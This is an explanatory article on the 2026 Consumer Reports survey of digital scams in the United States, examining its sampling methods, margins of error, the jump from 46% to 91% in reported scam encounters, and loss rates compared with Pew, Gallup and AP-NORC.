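# The 2026 Consumer Reports survey of digital scams in the United States

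## The report and how the survey was conducted

The *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* covers how adults in the United States encounter digital scams, how they avoid them and what happens when they don't. Consumer Reports published it with Aspen Digital and the Global Cyber Alliance on 1 October 2026. Its main findings are that 91% of adults have encountered a digital scam or cyberattack attempt and that 17% have lost money to one. Both figures come from a poll of 4,682 people, conducted in the spring of 2026 by NORC at the University of Chicago, a nonprofit research institution.

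Consumer Reports, founded in 1936, is an independent nonprofit that tests products, surveys consumers and campaigns for their rights. Aspen Digital is the technology and media policy arm of the Aspen Institute, a Washington think tank. The Global Cyber Alliance is a nonprofit that builds free security tools. The publishers have views on policy. Their introduction, for example, lists "poorly regulated payment platforms" among the reasons that scams have cost people billions. Those views could have affected the choice of questions and the commentary. The publishers had less room to influence who answered, because NORC ran the panel that supplied the respondents.

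The series began in October 2022 with a survey of 2,103 adults, largely about habits such as using strong passwords. Consumer Reports and Aspen Digital published that edition on their own, according to Aspen Digital's *Consumer Reports and Aspen Institute Reveal Consumer Attitudes Towards Cybersecurity* (2022). The Global Cyber Alliance had joined them by the *2024 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (Consumer Reports, Aspen Digital & Global Cyber Alliance, 2024). The 2026 edition is the fifth and is mostly about scams. The launch post, Higginbotham's *Scams are part of everyday American life* (2026), lists its topics as what made people suspicious, which payment methods let them recover money, and how social media use raises the risk.

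### What counts as a scam, an encounter and a victim

A digital scam is deception by phone, message or internet that aims to take money or personal information. A cyberattack uses technology to break into, damage or lock someone's accounts, data or devices. Consumer Reports asked about both in a single question, which was what types of "cyberattack or digital scam attempts" people had ever personally encountered. Respondents could tick any of eleven named types, plus "other". Only ransomware, which locks a person's files until they pay, is plainly a cyberattack. Most of the other named types, such as fake invoices and fake romances, are scams, so combined figures for "cyberattacks and scams" are mostly about scams.

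The survey counts someone as having encountered a scam if they have ever personally faced at least one type on its list, even if the attempt failed or happened ten years ago.

A victim is someone who lost money to a scam, even if their credit card company or other payment provider later refunded all of it. Someone who gave a scammer their Social Security number but no money does not count as a victim.

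### Two surveys

The main survey, which Consumer Reports calls the Cyber Readiness Survey, ran from 13 March to 10 April 2026. It included 4,682 interviews, more than twice as many as the surveys behind earlier editions, and has a margin of error of 1.91 percentage points. The larger sample helps most with questions about losses. If 17% of adults are victims, a sample of 2,000 contains about 340 of them, which is few to divide by age or payment method, while the 2026 sample contains roughly 800.

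A separate survey of 2,082 adults took place from 7 to 18 May 2026, with a margin of error of 2.55 percentage points. It was an edition of Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026), a monthly questionnaire on several unrelated subjects, which in May included premium fuel, printers and the energy use of data centers. Its cybersecurity questions covered encrypted messaging apps, ad blockers, browser settings and confidence in the privacy of personal data, but not scams. A much-promoted finding from this survey appears on Aspen Digital's launch page, *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), which reports that the share of people confident that their sensitive data stays private fell from 48% in 2025 to 32%. The scam figures all come from the spring survey.

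For both surveys, Consumer Reports says that every difference it mentions is statistically significant after controlling for gender, age, income, education, region, race or ethnicity, urban or rural residence, and political leaning. For instance, a gap between age groups had to remain significant after accounting for differences in income. If two percentages look different but the gap failed this test, the survey doesn't establish a real difference between them.

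### How NORC finds and interviews people

NORC drew both samples from AmeriSpeak, its probability panel, which is a standing group of survey participants recruited by random selection. Many cheap online polls instead use opt-in panels, where people sign themselves up. Nobody knows how likely a given American was to join an opt-in panel, so there is no statistical basis for projecting its members' answers to the country.

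NORC recruits by address, starting with the Postal Service's delivery list, which covers about 92% of households according to NORC's *Panel Design*. NORC's field staff raise that to 97% by visiting selected areas and listing the homes the postal file misses, many of them rural. NORC then picks addresses at random and writes to them, following up with postcards and phone calls.

NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025) puts the response to the first round of recruitment at about 6%. NORC then follows up with about one in five of the households that did not respond, using a FedEx package, a larger payment and a visit from an interviewer. About 28% of those households join. Since each household in this second round represents about five that did not respond, the combined rate is 6% plus 28% of the remaining 94%, or about 32%. NORC reports a rate of 32.9% for the years with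 a second round and 24.4% across all years, including one year without a second round.

The expensive second round changes who is in the panel. People who join only after a visit tend to be younger and poorer, and are more often Black or Hispanic. NORC also finds them less interested in the news and more reluctant to complete surveys, so a panel without them would overstate the public's interest in the news.

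After people join the panel, they still have to answer the particular survey. For a July 2026 poll on the same panel, the AP-NORC Center's *Survey Methodology* (2026) gives a recruitment rate of 24.9% and a completion rate of 29.7%, which multiply to a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. NORC says 12% to 18% is typical. Consumer Reports gives no response rate in the report's description of its surveys, but a rate in or near that range seems likely.

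A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer differ from the rest on what it measures. That is a particular concern with scams, because wary people tend to throw away unexpected letters that offer money for signing up to something. If wary people also lose less money to scams, the panel has too few of them and overstates losses. But if losing money is what makes people wary, the panel could understate losses. There is no good way to tell from the survey itself.

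Members choose at recruitment whether to take surveys on the web or by phone, and about 95% choose the web. Phone interviewers type answers into the same system, so NORC has one dataset. In the May survey, 1,957 people answered online and 125 by phone; 89 of the interviews were in Spanish. The phone group is important here because it includes people with no internet access, who presumably see fewer phishing emails and fake online shops. A web-only poll would probably have found more scam encounters.

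### What weighting does

Even a carefully recruited sample over-represents some groups and under-represents others. Weighting corrects this by counting some answers more than others. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the interviews, each respondent under 30 gets a weight of 2, and older respondents get weights a little below 1.

NORC's weighting procedure has more steps. It starts with each member's chance of selection, so a household recruited in the second round, which represents five, gets a weight about five times as large. It then adjusts for people who did not respond. The last step is raking, in which the statistician adjusts the weights to match census figures on one characteristic after another, repeating until all of them match at once. The characteristics for the May survey were age, gender, race and Hispanic ethnicity, housing tenure, telephone status,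 education and region.

Weighting can directly correct only for traits whose totals in the population are known. The Census Bureau publishes the number of renters, for example, but not the number of people who are gullible or who shop on obscure websites. If the sample has too many of either group, they stay overrepresented except to the extent that being in the group is correlated with age, education and the other traits used in the weighting.

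### The margin of error, worked through

The margin of error is the range around a survey percentage that reflects chance in who was in the sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, if NORC ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should land within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample, where everyone has the same chance of selection, the formula is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

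Here $p$ is the share giving an answer, $n$ is the number of interviews, and 1.96 is the multiplier that goes with 95% confidence. The result is largest when $p$ is one half. Pollsters normally quote that worst case, as the American Association for Public Opinion Research explains in AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). For the main survey it comes to

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{4682}} \approx 0.0143$$

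or 1.43 percentage points. Consumer Reports gives 1.91. The gap is the price of weighting and of the sample's design. When a few people count for a lot, the result depends heavily on who those few happen to be, and it jumps around more from one sample to the next. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which the variance exceeds that of a simple random sample. The margin grows with the square root of the variance, so squaring the ratio of the two margins recovers the design effect:

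$$\left(\frac{1.91}{1.43}\right)^2 \approx 1.78$$

Dividing 4,682 by 1.78 gives an effective sample of about 2,630, so the survey is as precise as a simple random sample of that size. The same calculation works for the other two polls on the panel.

| Survey | Interviews | Margin if simple random | Reported margin | Implied design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main survey, March–April 2026 | 4,682 | 1.43 | 1.91 | 1.78 | 2,630 |
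| Consumer Reports, May 2026 | 2,082 | 2.15 | 2.55 | 1.41 | 1,480 |
| AP-NORC Center, July 2026 | 1,165 | 2.87 | 3.7 | 1.66 | 700 |

A design effect of 1.78 is within the normal range for AmeriSpeak, where NORC aims to keep it below 2. Much of it probably comes from recruitment. About a third of active households were recruited in the second round, with starting weights about five times larger than those of first-round households. A sample with that mix would have a design effect of about 1.66 before any other adjustment, though this estimate is rough because NORC trims extreme weights and second-round recruits answer fewer surveys. Some pollsters leave the design effect out of the margin of error they publish. The Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* points out that this overstates a survey's precision. Consumer Reports evidently included the design effect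 in its margin.

The quoted margin of error of 1.91 points is too wide for some results and much too narrow for others. Assuming the same design effect throughout, the margin is about 1.1 points for the 91% figure and 1.4 points for the 17% figure. For percentages based only on the roughly 800 victims, it is up to 4.6 points, and it is wider still for any subgroup of victims.

### What the margin leaves out

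The margin of error accounts only for chance in who was sampled. It doesn't account for wrong answers, which people could give even if the sample were perfect.

In *The Scope of the Problem*, a review of how researchers measure fraud, Deevy and Beals (2013) note that people most often forget minor incidents that cost them little, a description that fits the typical scam text. They recommend asking about specific types of fraud, as Consumer Reports did with its list, because a concrete description prompts recall better than the word "fraud" does. Asking about "ever" rather than the past year also avoids counts inflated by the common mistake of remembering an old event as recent, but it requires respondents to search their memory of a whole lifetime.

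Embarrassment is probably a bigger problem for the loss figures. One study interviewed known fraud victims. When asked simply, only 10–20% of the investment victims and 14–56% of the lottery victims acknowledged the fraud, depending on the phrasing, according to a summary of *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud*. In a follow-up, 62% of investment victims acknowledged it when asked a series of more specific questions. The groups were small (80 of each type in the main study) and people may find these frauds especially shameful, so the rates don't apply directly to someone who bought a fake handbag. But even much milder reluctance would make 17% an underestimate. The web format should help somewhat, because people admit more online than to an interviewer.

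Wording and context also affect survey results. Beals (2014), in *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization*, gave 3,000 adults identical fraud questions under different titles and introductions. Among those who thought they were taking a survey about crime and had first answered questions on robbery and assault, 24% reported fraud in the past year, compared with 28% of those given a neutral introduction. Definitions affect the rate far more. Beals found an overall rate of 26% without requiring that the person had lost money, while a government survey by Morgan (2021), in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, found that 1.25% of adults had been victims of personal financial fraud in the previous 12 months. The samples and years differ, but sampling error explains little of this twentyfold gap.

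Question order may also have affected the May survey. Consumer Reports always placed the cybersecurity questions last, after a block that opened with the statement that many companies sell data about their customers. Respondents then rated their confidence that their own data was private. Some of the fall in confidence from 48% to 32% could be a reaction to that statement, unless the 2025 questionnaire included a similar one.

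Some people also never find out that they were defrauded. *Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries* gives illegal lotteries and bogus charities as examples of frauds whose victims may find out only when the authorities contact them. The Consumer Reports list includes a request for donations "that turned out to be fake". Someone who gave to a fake charity and still believes in it would not tick that box, and someone who mistook a counterfeit for the real product would not report it either.

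## How the survey arrived at nine in ten

The 91% includes every respondent who ticked at least one of the twelve boxes on Consumer Reports' list. Someone who once got a suspicious text therefore counts the same as someone who has dealt with fake invoices, a fake bank official and ransomware.

### What people ticked

Most adults, 78%, had received unexpected spam from a stranger, and 77% had received an email or text meant to get them to click a suspect link or open an attachment. The next most common were bills for something they never ordered and scammers who claimed to be from an organization such as a bank or the IRS, at 55% each. About a third said a scammer had pretended to be someone they know.

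The other six named types were fake investments, fake charity appeals, fake romances, ransomware, online purchases that never arrived, and online purchases that were counterfeit or deceptively advertised. None exceeded 36%.

The percentages for all twelve boxes add up to 457%, so the average adult ticked about 4.6 of them. Among the 91% who ticked at least one, the average was five. This lends the headline figure some support, because it suggests that the 91% aren't mainly people who remembered one odd text message.

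Still, some of the answer choices are broad. A spam message from a stranger may be an advertisement or a political campaign's appeal rather than an attempt to steal money. (Consumer Reports shortened this item for its chart, so respondents may have seen a narrower description.) "Deceptively advertised" could cover a disappointing gadget from a legal shop, and some of the packages that never arrived were presumably lost. "Attempt" is also an odd word for the two purchase items, since the buyer has already paid.

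News coverage often made the figure sound worse than it is. Consumer Reports (2026) used "targeted" in its press release headline, which is defensible, although most spam goes to huge numbers of people, not to anyone in particular. The title of Scripps News' *9 in 10 Americans have been hit by a scam. Have you?* (2026) is wrong on any ordinary reading of "hit", because most people who encountered an attempt lost nothing.

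### How much depends on the spam item

Spam is the most common item and the one least certain to involve a scam. The published percentages set limits on what the total would be without it, but don't give an exact figure.

The total couldn't fall below 77%, because everyone who ticked suspect links would still count. It couldn't exceed 91% either, and would stay there only if everyone who ticked spam had also ticked something else. So

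$$77\% \le \text{total without spam} \le 91\%$$

and at most 14% of adults are in the headline figure because of spam alone.

The truth is probably nearer the top of that range. To get all the way down to 77%, every single person who ticked a fake invoice, a fake charity or any other box besides spam would also have to have ticked suspect links. Some overlap of this kind is certain. The share who ticked both spam and links is at least

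$$78\% + 77\% - 91\% = 64\%$$

of adults. But complete overlap across nine other types of scam would be strange, especially as some of them, like counterfeit goods, have nothing to do with suspicious messages. A total in the mid-to-high 80s seems likely.

Without the top two items, the lower limit drops to 55%, the share who had received a fake invoice, while the upper limit stays at 91%. Only the individual answers could narrow this range.

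In any survey that counts people who tick at least one box, adding a box can raise the total but never lower it. A rare item such as ransomware adds almost nothing, because nearly everyone who has faced ransomware has presumably also received a phishing email. A common, loosely worded item can add a lot. Two surveys with different lists can therefore get different totals from people with identical experiences.

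### Why 46% became 91%

In the two previous years, Consumer Reports got a figure about half as large. The toplines for April 2024 and April 2025 both show 46% of adults saying they had encountered an attempt. BGR's *Digital Fraud Is On The Rise* gives 48% for 2025, but that appears to be a mix-up. Aspen Digital's *2025 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* gives 46%, which it describes as unchanged, and uses 48% for the share of social media users who had received direct messages that looked like scams.

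| | April 2024 | April 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the question | Definition, then yes or no | Definition, then yes or no | List of eleven types plus "other" |
| Period | Ever | Ever | Ever |
| Interviews | 2,042 | 2,158 | 4,682 |
| Encountered an attempt | 46% | 46% | 91% |

The earlier question was "Have you ever personally encountered a cyberattack or a digital scam attempt?" It followed a definition of a cyberattack or digital scam as bad actors using technology to harm, steal from or deceive people over the internet, with examples such as hacking into systems, spreading viruses and tricking people into revealing personal information.

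Neither Higginbotham's launch post nor the page of the report that presents the 91% compares it with earlier years. But the press release refers to "the rise of digital scams", and CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* opens by describing digital fraud as skyrocketing and gives the nine in ten figure next. Anyone who then looks up last year's figure will find an apparent doubling. Sampling error accounts for at most about three points of the difference. The other 42 or so must come from a real rise, the new question or both.

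A real rise of this size is close to impossible because the question was whether people had ever encountered a scam attempt. Anyone who had by April 2025 would still count in 2026, so the share can grow only when people encounter their first. In 2025, 54% said they never had. For the share to reach 91% a year later, 83% of that group (45 of the 54 percentage points) would have had to encounter their first attempt within about twelve months. The share had not changed in the twelve months before that.

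There is also direct evidence that 46% was much too low. The Pew Research Center, which also uses a probability panel, surveyed 9,397 adults from 14 to 20 April 2025, while Consumer Reports was asking its yes-or-no question. Pew found that 73% of adults had experienced some kind of online scam or attack, and that most got scam calls, texts and emails at least weekly. More than half of adults had therefore encountered a scam attempt, so many people who had received scam messages must have told Consumer Reports that they had never encountered one.

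Consumer Reports' 2025 survey supports the same conclusion. Social media users made up 84% of adults, and 48% of them had received direct messages in the past 12 months that seemed to be part of a scam or fraud attempt. That is about 40% of all adults. If all of them also answered "yes" to the general question of whether they had ever encountered a scam attempt, then only another 6% of adults had ever encountered one by email, text, phone or any other route without also getting a recent one on social media. That is hard to believe, because email and texts were the most common places for scams to begin. Otherwise, some people reported a scam message on social media and then answered "no" to the general question, which came immediately after.

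These people probably weren't being careless. "Cyberattack" and "digital scam attempt" sound like incidents a person might report to a bank or tell a friend about, while a text about an unpaid toll is just something to delete. People who are asked a general question try to remember an incident and often can't, but they recognize something that happened recently when they see a list that includes suspect links.

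The 2024 and 2025 surveys included a list of ten methods, including phishing, impersonation of a bank and fake tech support. But only people who had already answered "yes" saw it, so it couldn't help the others remember. The 2026 survey made the list part of the question itself.

#### Broader definition or better recall

The new question could have raised the total by counting things that the old definition left out, or by prompting people to report things that the old definition already included.

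Spam from strangers is the most obvious candidate for a newly counted experience, but it accounts for at most 14 points of the 45-point increase, leaving at least 31 to explain. Suspect links alone bring the total to 77%, and they fit the old definition, which mentioned tricking people into revealing personal information. So most of the increase comes from people reporting experiences they could have reported before. A sudden real rise is implausible, so better recall and recognition are the likely reason.

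Among people who had encountered an attempt, the share unsure what kind of platform it began on also rose, from 5% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. As a share of all adults, the rise was from about 2% to 19%. The answer options may have changed as well, but this is what one would expect if the list had brought in many people whose most recent encounter was too trivial to remember properly.

The National Crime Victimization Survey, which the US government uses to measure crime, including crime not reported to the police, is a well-known precedent. A redesign introduced in 1992 added many more cues to help people remember incidents, including ones they might not think of as crimes. Measured rates of assault and rape rose substantially. The statisticians could tell that the redesign was responsible because, for a time, they gave the old questionnaire to one part of the sample and the new one to another.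 Deevy and Beals' advice to ask about specific types of fraud follows the same logic.

The comparison is imperfect because the crime survey asks about a recent, fixed period and follows up each incident in detail, while Consumer Reports asked about a whole lifetime and accepted a ticked box as an answer. If anything, a list could affect answers more when the question covers a lifetime, since people have more to forget.

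Consumer Reports could run the same kind of test. With 4,682 respondents, it could put the old question to a random half and still have a margin of error of about 2.7 points, small enough to detect a gap of this size. It could also have asked the old question in its May 2026 survey, but it didn't. Without a 2026 answer to that question, nobody can say exactly how much of the increase is real. Nearly all of the increase probably comes from the new question, and the true share of adults who had encountered an attempt was probably already close to 90% in 2024 and 2025.

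Scams may still be increasing. The average person could easily be getting twice as many scam messages as in 2024, and the share of people who say they have ever encountered one would hardly change.

### What other surveys of attempts found

The best comparison is a poll that used the same panel, AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), which found that 92% of adults encounter scam attempts at least once a month. It covered texts, calls, emails, and online messages or advertisements that people suspect are scams.

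For these results, AP-NORC interviewed 1,133 adults from 19 to 23 February 2026, less than three weeks before Consumer Reports began its own interviews. The margin of error was 4.0 points. AP-NORC did not publish the results until 25 June, and stories such as Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) appeared the next day.

The two polls differ by a single point, which is well within the margin of error, although taken literally they contradict each other, since the share who encounter a scam every month can't be larger than the share who have ever encountered one. If both are roughly right, almost everyone in the 91% who have ever encountered a scam attempt encounters one every month.

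Surveys about the past 12 months have produced less consistent results. Iris (2026), which sells identity protection, reported that 69% of Americans had been exposed to a scam in the past year. The survey covered 1,015 members of an online panel and ran from 2 to 4 March 2026, according to the *2026 ICC Key Findings Report* (2026). F-Secure's *U.S. Cyber Crime Climbing* (2024) put the share of Americans targeted by a scam attempt in the past year at 90%. F-Secure also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security software. It published its figure in November 2024, seven months after Consumer Reports' yes-or-no question had produced a lifetime figure of 46%.

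The highest number comes from the technology site CNET, which found that 96% of adults receive at least one scam email, text or phone call each week (ClickOnDetroit, 2025).

| Survey | Date | Period | What counted | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET, via ClickOnDetroit | 2025 | Each week | Scam email, text or call | 96% |
| AP-NORC | February 2026 | At least monthly | Suspected scam messages, calls or ads | 92% |
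| Consumer Reports | March–April 2026 | Ever | Any item on the list | 91% |
| F-Secure | Published November 2024 | Past year | Targeted by a digital scam attempt | 90% |
| Pew Research Center | April 2025 | Ever | Experienced an online scam or attack | 73% |
| Iris | March 2026 | Past year | Exposed to a scam | 69% |
| AP-NORC | February 2026 | Daily | Suspected scam messages, calls or ads | 58% |
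| Consumer Reports | April 2025 | Ever | "Yes" to the general question | 46% |

The table has a weekly figure at the top and an "ever" figure at the bottom, but a single survey that asked the same people about all of these periods, using the same definition, would get its highest figure for "ever" and its lowest for "daily". Some of this is due to differences in who took part, as the Iris poll in particular used a volunteer panel. But the wording clearly affects the figures more than the period does. Questions about messages people receive get figures of 90% or more, while "experienced" and "encountered a cyberattack" suggest something more serious and get lower ones.

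### When the period matters

The period can still make a large difference, depending on how common the event is. Suppose everyone has the same chance $p$ of an event in any given month, and that one month doesn't affect the next. The share of people who experience it at least once in $n$ months is then

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Chance in a month | Within a year | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
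| 50% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 72% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 11% | 45% | 70% |

Scam messages are so common that almost everyone receives one within a month, so asking about a year or a lifetime raises the figure very little. The period matters much more for rarer events. If something happens to 1% of people in a month, the ten-year figure is six times the one-year figure. Losing money to a scam is far closer to this second case, so comparing loss rates requires first checking the period each one covers.

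Real people don't all have the same chance. Some adults have no email address or rarely use a phone, and their chance is close to zero however long the period. This is one reason the total would level off at around nine in ten. Others get plenty of scam messages but don't notice them, because a spam filter catches the messages or they delete anything unfamiliar without reading it.

The rarer items on the list probably depend on the long period. About a third of adults told Consumer Reports that a scammer had at some point pretended to be someone they know. When AP-NORC asked people exposed to scam attempts what the scams involved, only 21% of those aged 60 or older and 6% of those under 30 mentioned impersonation of a friend or relative. The questions were worded differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with a kind of scam that many people encounter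 once or twice in their lives and few encounter regularly.

Reporters sometimes mistake lifetime figures for annual ones. Security Management's *Texting Scam Attempts Increased 50 Percent This Year* (2025) described the people who answered "yes" in 2025 as having encountered a scam "in the past year", but the question covered their whole lives. This mistake is serious for figures on losses, where the period matters most.

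The 91% also has little room to grow. If Consumer Reports asks the same question in 2027, the answer will probably be about the same whether the number of scam messages has doubled or halved. AP-NORC's figure, the 58% who get scam messages daily, is better for tracking change because it could still move a long way in either direction.

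## How many people lost money, and how much

Consumer Reports found that 17% of US adults had at some point lost money to a digital scam or cyberattack. Of all adults, 10% lost the money permanently and 7% were able to recover it because of their payment method, such as a credit card.

| Out of 1,000 adults | Number |
|---|---|
| Encountered at least one attempt | 910 |
| Encountered an attempt but lost no money | 740 |
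| Lost money | 170 |
| Lost money but recovered it | 70 |
| Lost money and never got it back | 100 |

About one in five people who had encountered a scam attempt had lost money to one, and about one in nine had lost money and never got it back. The share of scam messages that succeed is far lower. Someone who gets one scam message a day for ten years and falls for just one counts as a victim, even though more than 3,600 attempts failed.

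The split between permanent and recovered losses doesn't clearly account for people who got back only some of their money, such as someone whose bank returned half of it or someone who got a refund after one scam but not after another.

### What people think of as losing money

The best evidence that people leave out some losses comes from the Pew Research Center's April 2025 survey. *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025) reports that 36% of adults had bought something online that was counterfeit or never arrived, and had not received a refund. These people lost money by any ordinary definition, but only 21% of adults told Pew that they had ever lost money because of an online scam or attack. So at least 15% of adults had paid for a fake or missing product without getting a refund, yet didn't say they had lost money to a scam.

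In the Consumer Reports survey, more than a quarter of adults said they had bought a product online that never arrived, well above the 17% who said they had lost money to a scam. Refunds could explain some of the gap, but many people probably don't think of a small undelivered purchase as losing money to a scam. If every unrefunded fake or missing product counted, the share of victims would be much higher than 17%, though many of the additional losses would be small.

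### Why the typical loss is small and the total is huge

The median loss in the Consumer Reports survey was $235, including money that victims later recovered. The median among people who never got their money back could differ if small losses are easier or harder to recover than large ones.

Total losses can be very large even when the median loss is low. Suppose ten people lose $20, $40, $80, $150, $220, $250, $400, $900, $3,000 and $60,000. The median is $235, halfway between the fifth and sixth amounts. The total is $65,060 and the mean is $6,506, with the $60,000 loss making up 92% of the total. If that loss had been $600,000 instead, the total would be about nine times as large, but the median would still be $235.

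Multiplying the median loss by the number of victims doesn't work as an estimate of total losses. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so 17% is about 46 million people, and $235 each comes to about $11 billion. That is less than the losses people report to the federal government in a single year, even though the 17% includes people who lost money at any point in their lives.

For scams in 2025, Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports a median loss of $500 and a mean of $5,578. The middle half of losses ran from $125 to $2,000. Gallup surveyed a probability sample of 5,173 adults in partnership with the Stop Scams Alliance. Banks, phone companies and technology firms, including JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta, funded the work. Gallup's median is higher than Consumer Reports', probably in part because Gallup asked only about each household's most expensive scam that year.

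Losing even a few hundred dollars can cause hardship. Gallup cites a Federal Reserve estimate that 31% of adults could cover an unexpected expense of $500 at most from their savings. In Gallup's own survey, 46% of people in households that had experienced a scam said it caused moderate or severe financial hardship, rising to 58% in households earning under $80,000. Even among those who recovered all their money, 38% said the same, presumably because bills came due before the money was returned. Pew's respondents reported less harm. Of those who had lost money, 30% said it hurt their finances a great deal or a fair amount, and 43% said it hurt them little or not at all. Pew included losses from any point in people's lives and also counted people whose card a hacker had used, who often get their money back.

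### Did losses double?

About 9% of adults told Consumer Reports in 2024, and again in 2025, that they had lost money to a scam, and 17% did in 2026. The earlier figures are not directly comparable with the 2026 figure because, according to the toplines for 2024 and 2025, Consumer Reports asked a different question in those years and asked it of fewer people.

The earlier yes-or-no question was "Have you ever lost money to a cyberattack or a digital scam?" Consumer Reports asked it only of the 46% of adults who had just said they had encountered an attempt. In both years 19% of that group said yes, which is about 9% of all adults.

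The wording doesn't mention refunds. Someone whose card company reversed a charge could reasonably have answered yes, because the scammer took their money, or no, because they got it back. If everyone who got a refund answered no, the comparable figure for 2026 is the 10% who lost money permanently, and the rise from 9% is within the margin of error. If they all answered yes, the comparable figure is 17%, and the rise of 8 points is about four times the margin of error for the difference.

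The larger problem is that Consumer Reports didn't ask about losses among the 54% of adults who said they had never encountered an attempt. The comparison with other surveys in the previous section showed that many of them had encountered scams. For the true share of victims in 2025 to have been 17%, about 15% of this group would have to have lost money. That is plausible, since people who bought fake goods may not have thought the question about attempts applied to them.

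Pew's figure from the same month was 21%, more than twice Consumer Reports' figure, which makes it more likely that Consumer Reports' figure is too low. Pew's definition was broader in some respects, but probably not by enough to explain all of the difference.

In 2026, the share of victims among people who had encountered a scam attempt stayed at 19%. It would have dropped to about 10% if the new list of scam types had only added people who remembered a spam text but lost no money. So the new question must also have brought in a good number of victims, unless the treatment of refunds accounts for the whole difference.

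A real rise of 8 points would also mean that at least 8% of adults lost money for the first time within about a year. Gallup found that 6% of adults were scammed in 2025, including people who had been scammed before. Gallup left out hacking that involved no deception, so 6% isn't a strict upper limit, but it makes 8% hard to believe.

The share of adults who have lost money may well have risen somewhat, but these surveys can't show by how much, and they don't support a claim that it doubled.

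### Who loses money

In 2025, 37% of Black Americans who had encountered an attempt had lost money, compared with 15% of white Americans, according to Aspen Digital. The share fell as income rose, from 29% in households earning less than $30,000 to 24%, 19% and then 10% in those earning $100,000 or more. Both differences remained significant after the publishers controlled for the same characteristics as in 2026, so income does not fully account for the racial gap, nor race for the income gap.

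The size of the racial gap is uncertain because only 1,067 people answered the question about losses. If about 12% of them were Black, the 37% figure for Black respondents comes from roughly 130 people and has a margin of error of around 10 points. The true ratio could plausibly be between about two to one and three to one, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The 2024 survey found almost the same pattern. Axios' *Online scammers duping 20% of the U.S. adults they encounter* (2024) reported that a third of Black respondents, 30% of Hispanic respondents and 13% of white respondents had lost money. These are shares of the people who said they had encountered an attempt. If they were shares of everyone in each group, the national figure would be about 17%, but it was 9% that year.

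That base can distort comparisons between groups. If one group counts any suspicious text as a scam encounter and another counts only something serious, the second group will have a higher percentage of victims even if both groups lose money equally often.

Pew's percentages avoid this problem because they are shares of all adults:

| Group | Consumer Reports, April 2025: lost money, among those who encountered an attempt | Pew, April 2025: lost money, among all adults |
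|---|---|---|
| Black | 37% | 29% |
| White | 15% | 18% |
| Lowest income group | 29% | 26% |
| Highest income group | 10% | 15% |

In Pew's survey, Black adults were 1.6 times as likely as white adults to have lost money, and the lowest income group was 1.7 times as likely as the highest. In Consumer Reports' survey, those ratios were 2.5 and 2.9. The surveys also used different income brackets and definitions of a loss, so the difference in whom they counted may not explain all of the gap between their ratios. Still, Pew's ratios are probably the better guide to the population as a whole. Gallup also found higher rates among people of color, adults with lower incomes and those without a bachelor's degree.

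One explanation for the racial gap is that Black and Hispanic adults are more likely to be victimized repeatedly, which gives them more chances to lose money. Pew asked about six types of scam or attack, and Gottfried and colleagues found that Black, Hispanic and white adults were about equally likely to have experienced at least one. But 31% of Black adults and 28% of Hispanic adults had experienced three or more, compared with 18% of white adults.

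Aspen Digital suggests another explanation, based on a 2021 report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Complaints the FTC received from communities of color more often involved debit cards, cash, cryptocurrency or money orders, which offer less protection than credit cards. This could explain why some victims have more trouble getting their money back. It explains the 37% only if people who received refunds told Consumer Reports that they hadn't lost money, and the survey question didn't specify whether to count refunded money as lost. The FTC also found that scams involving student loan forgiveness, fake business opportunities and pyramid schemes disproportionately affected Black or Latino communities, which could raise losses regardless of payment method.

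#### What the 2026 survey adds

Neither Higginbotham's launch post nor the summary that Consumer Reports and its partners released with the 2026 report gives loss rates by race or income. The published 2026 results do include differences in who recovered their money:

| Victims | Share who recovered money | Does the difference survive controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 and over | 53% | Yes, compared with younger groups (39% or lower) |
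| Hispanic | 46% | Yes, compared with Black victims |
| White | 45% | No, compared with Black victims |
| Black | 29% | See the rows above |

The controls probably explain why 46% differs significantly from 29% while 45% does not. If white victims tend to be older, for example, and older people recover money more often, then age accounts for some of the gap between white and Black victims. The rest could be chance, or a real difference that the survey was too small to detect, since only a minority of its roughly 800 victims were Black.

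#### Age

In Pew's survey, 26% of adults under 30 had ever lost money to a scam, compared with 15% of those 65 and over, even though the younger group had had far fewer years in which to lose any. Gallup found similar rates across age groups for 2025 alone. Yet 84% of Pew's respondents said that adults aged 65 and over were extremely or very likely to fall victim, and only 22% said this of adults aged 30 and under.

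Older people may have forgotten more incidents or may be more reluctant to admit them. None of these figures measures how much each person lost, so older people could still lose more per scam.

### Comparing Consumer Reports with Pew and Gallup

| Survey | Period | What counted | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, February 2026 | Ever | Lost money or personal information to a scam | About 30% |
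| Gallup, published June 2026 | Adult life | Deceived by a scammer into losing money | 24% |
| Pew, April 2025 | Ever | Lost money because of an online scam or attack | 21% |
| Consumer Reports, March–April 2026 | Ever | Lost money to a digital scam or cyberattack, even if recovered | 17% |
| Consumer Reports, March–April 2026 | Ever | Lost money and never got it back | 10% |
| Consumer Reports, April 2025 | Ever | "Yes" to losing money, among those who had encountered an attempt | 9% |
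| Gallup, published June 2026 | During 2025 | Deceived by a scammer into losing money | 6% |

AP-NORC's figure (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026, *Americans are inundated with suspected scams*) is the highest because it includes people who gave away personal information but no money.

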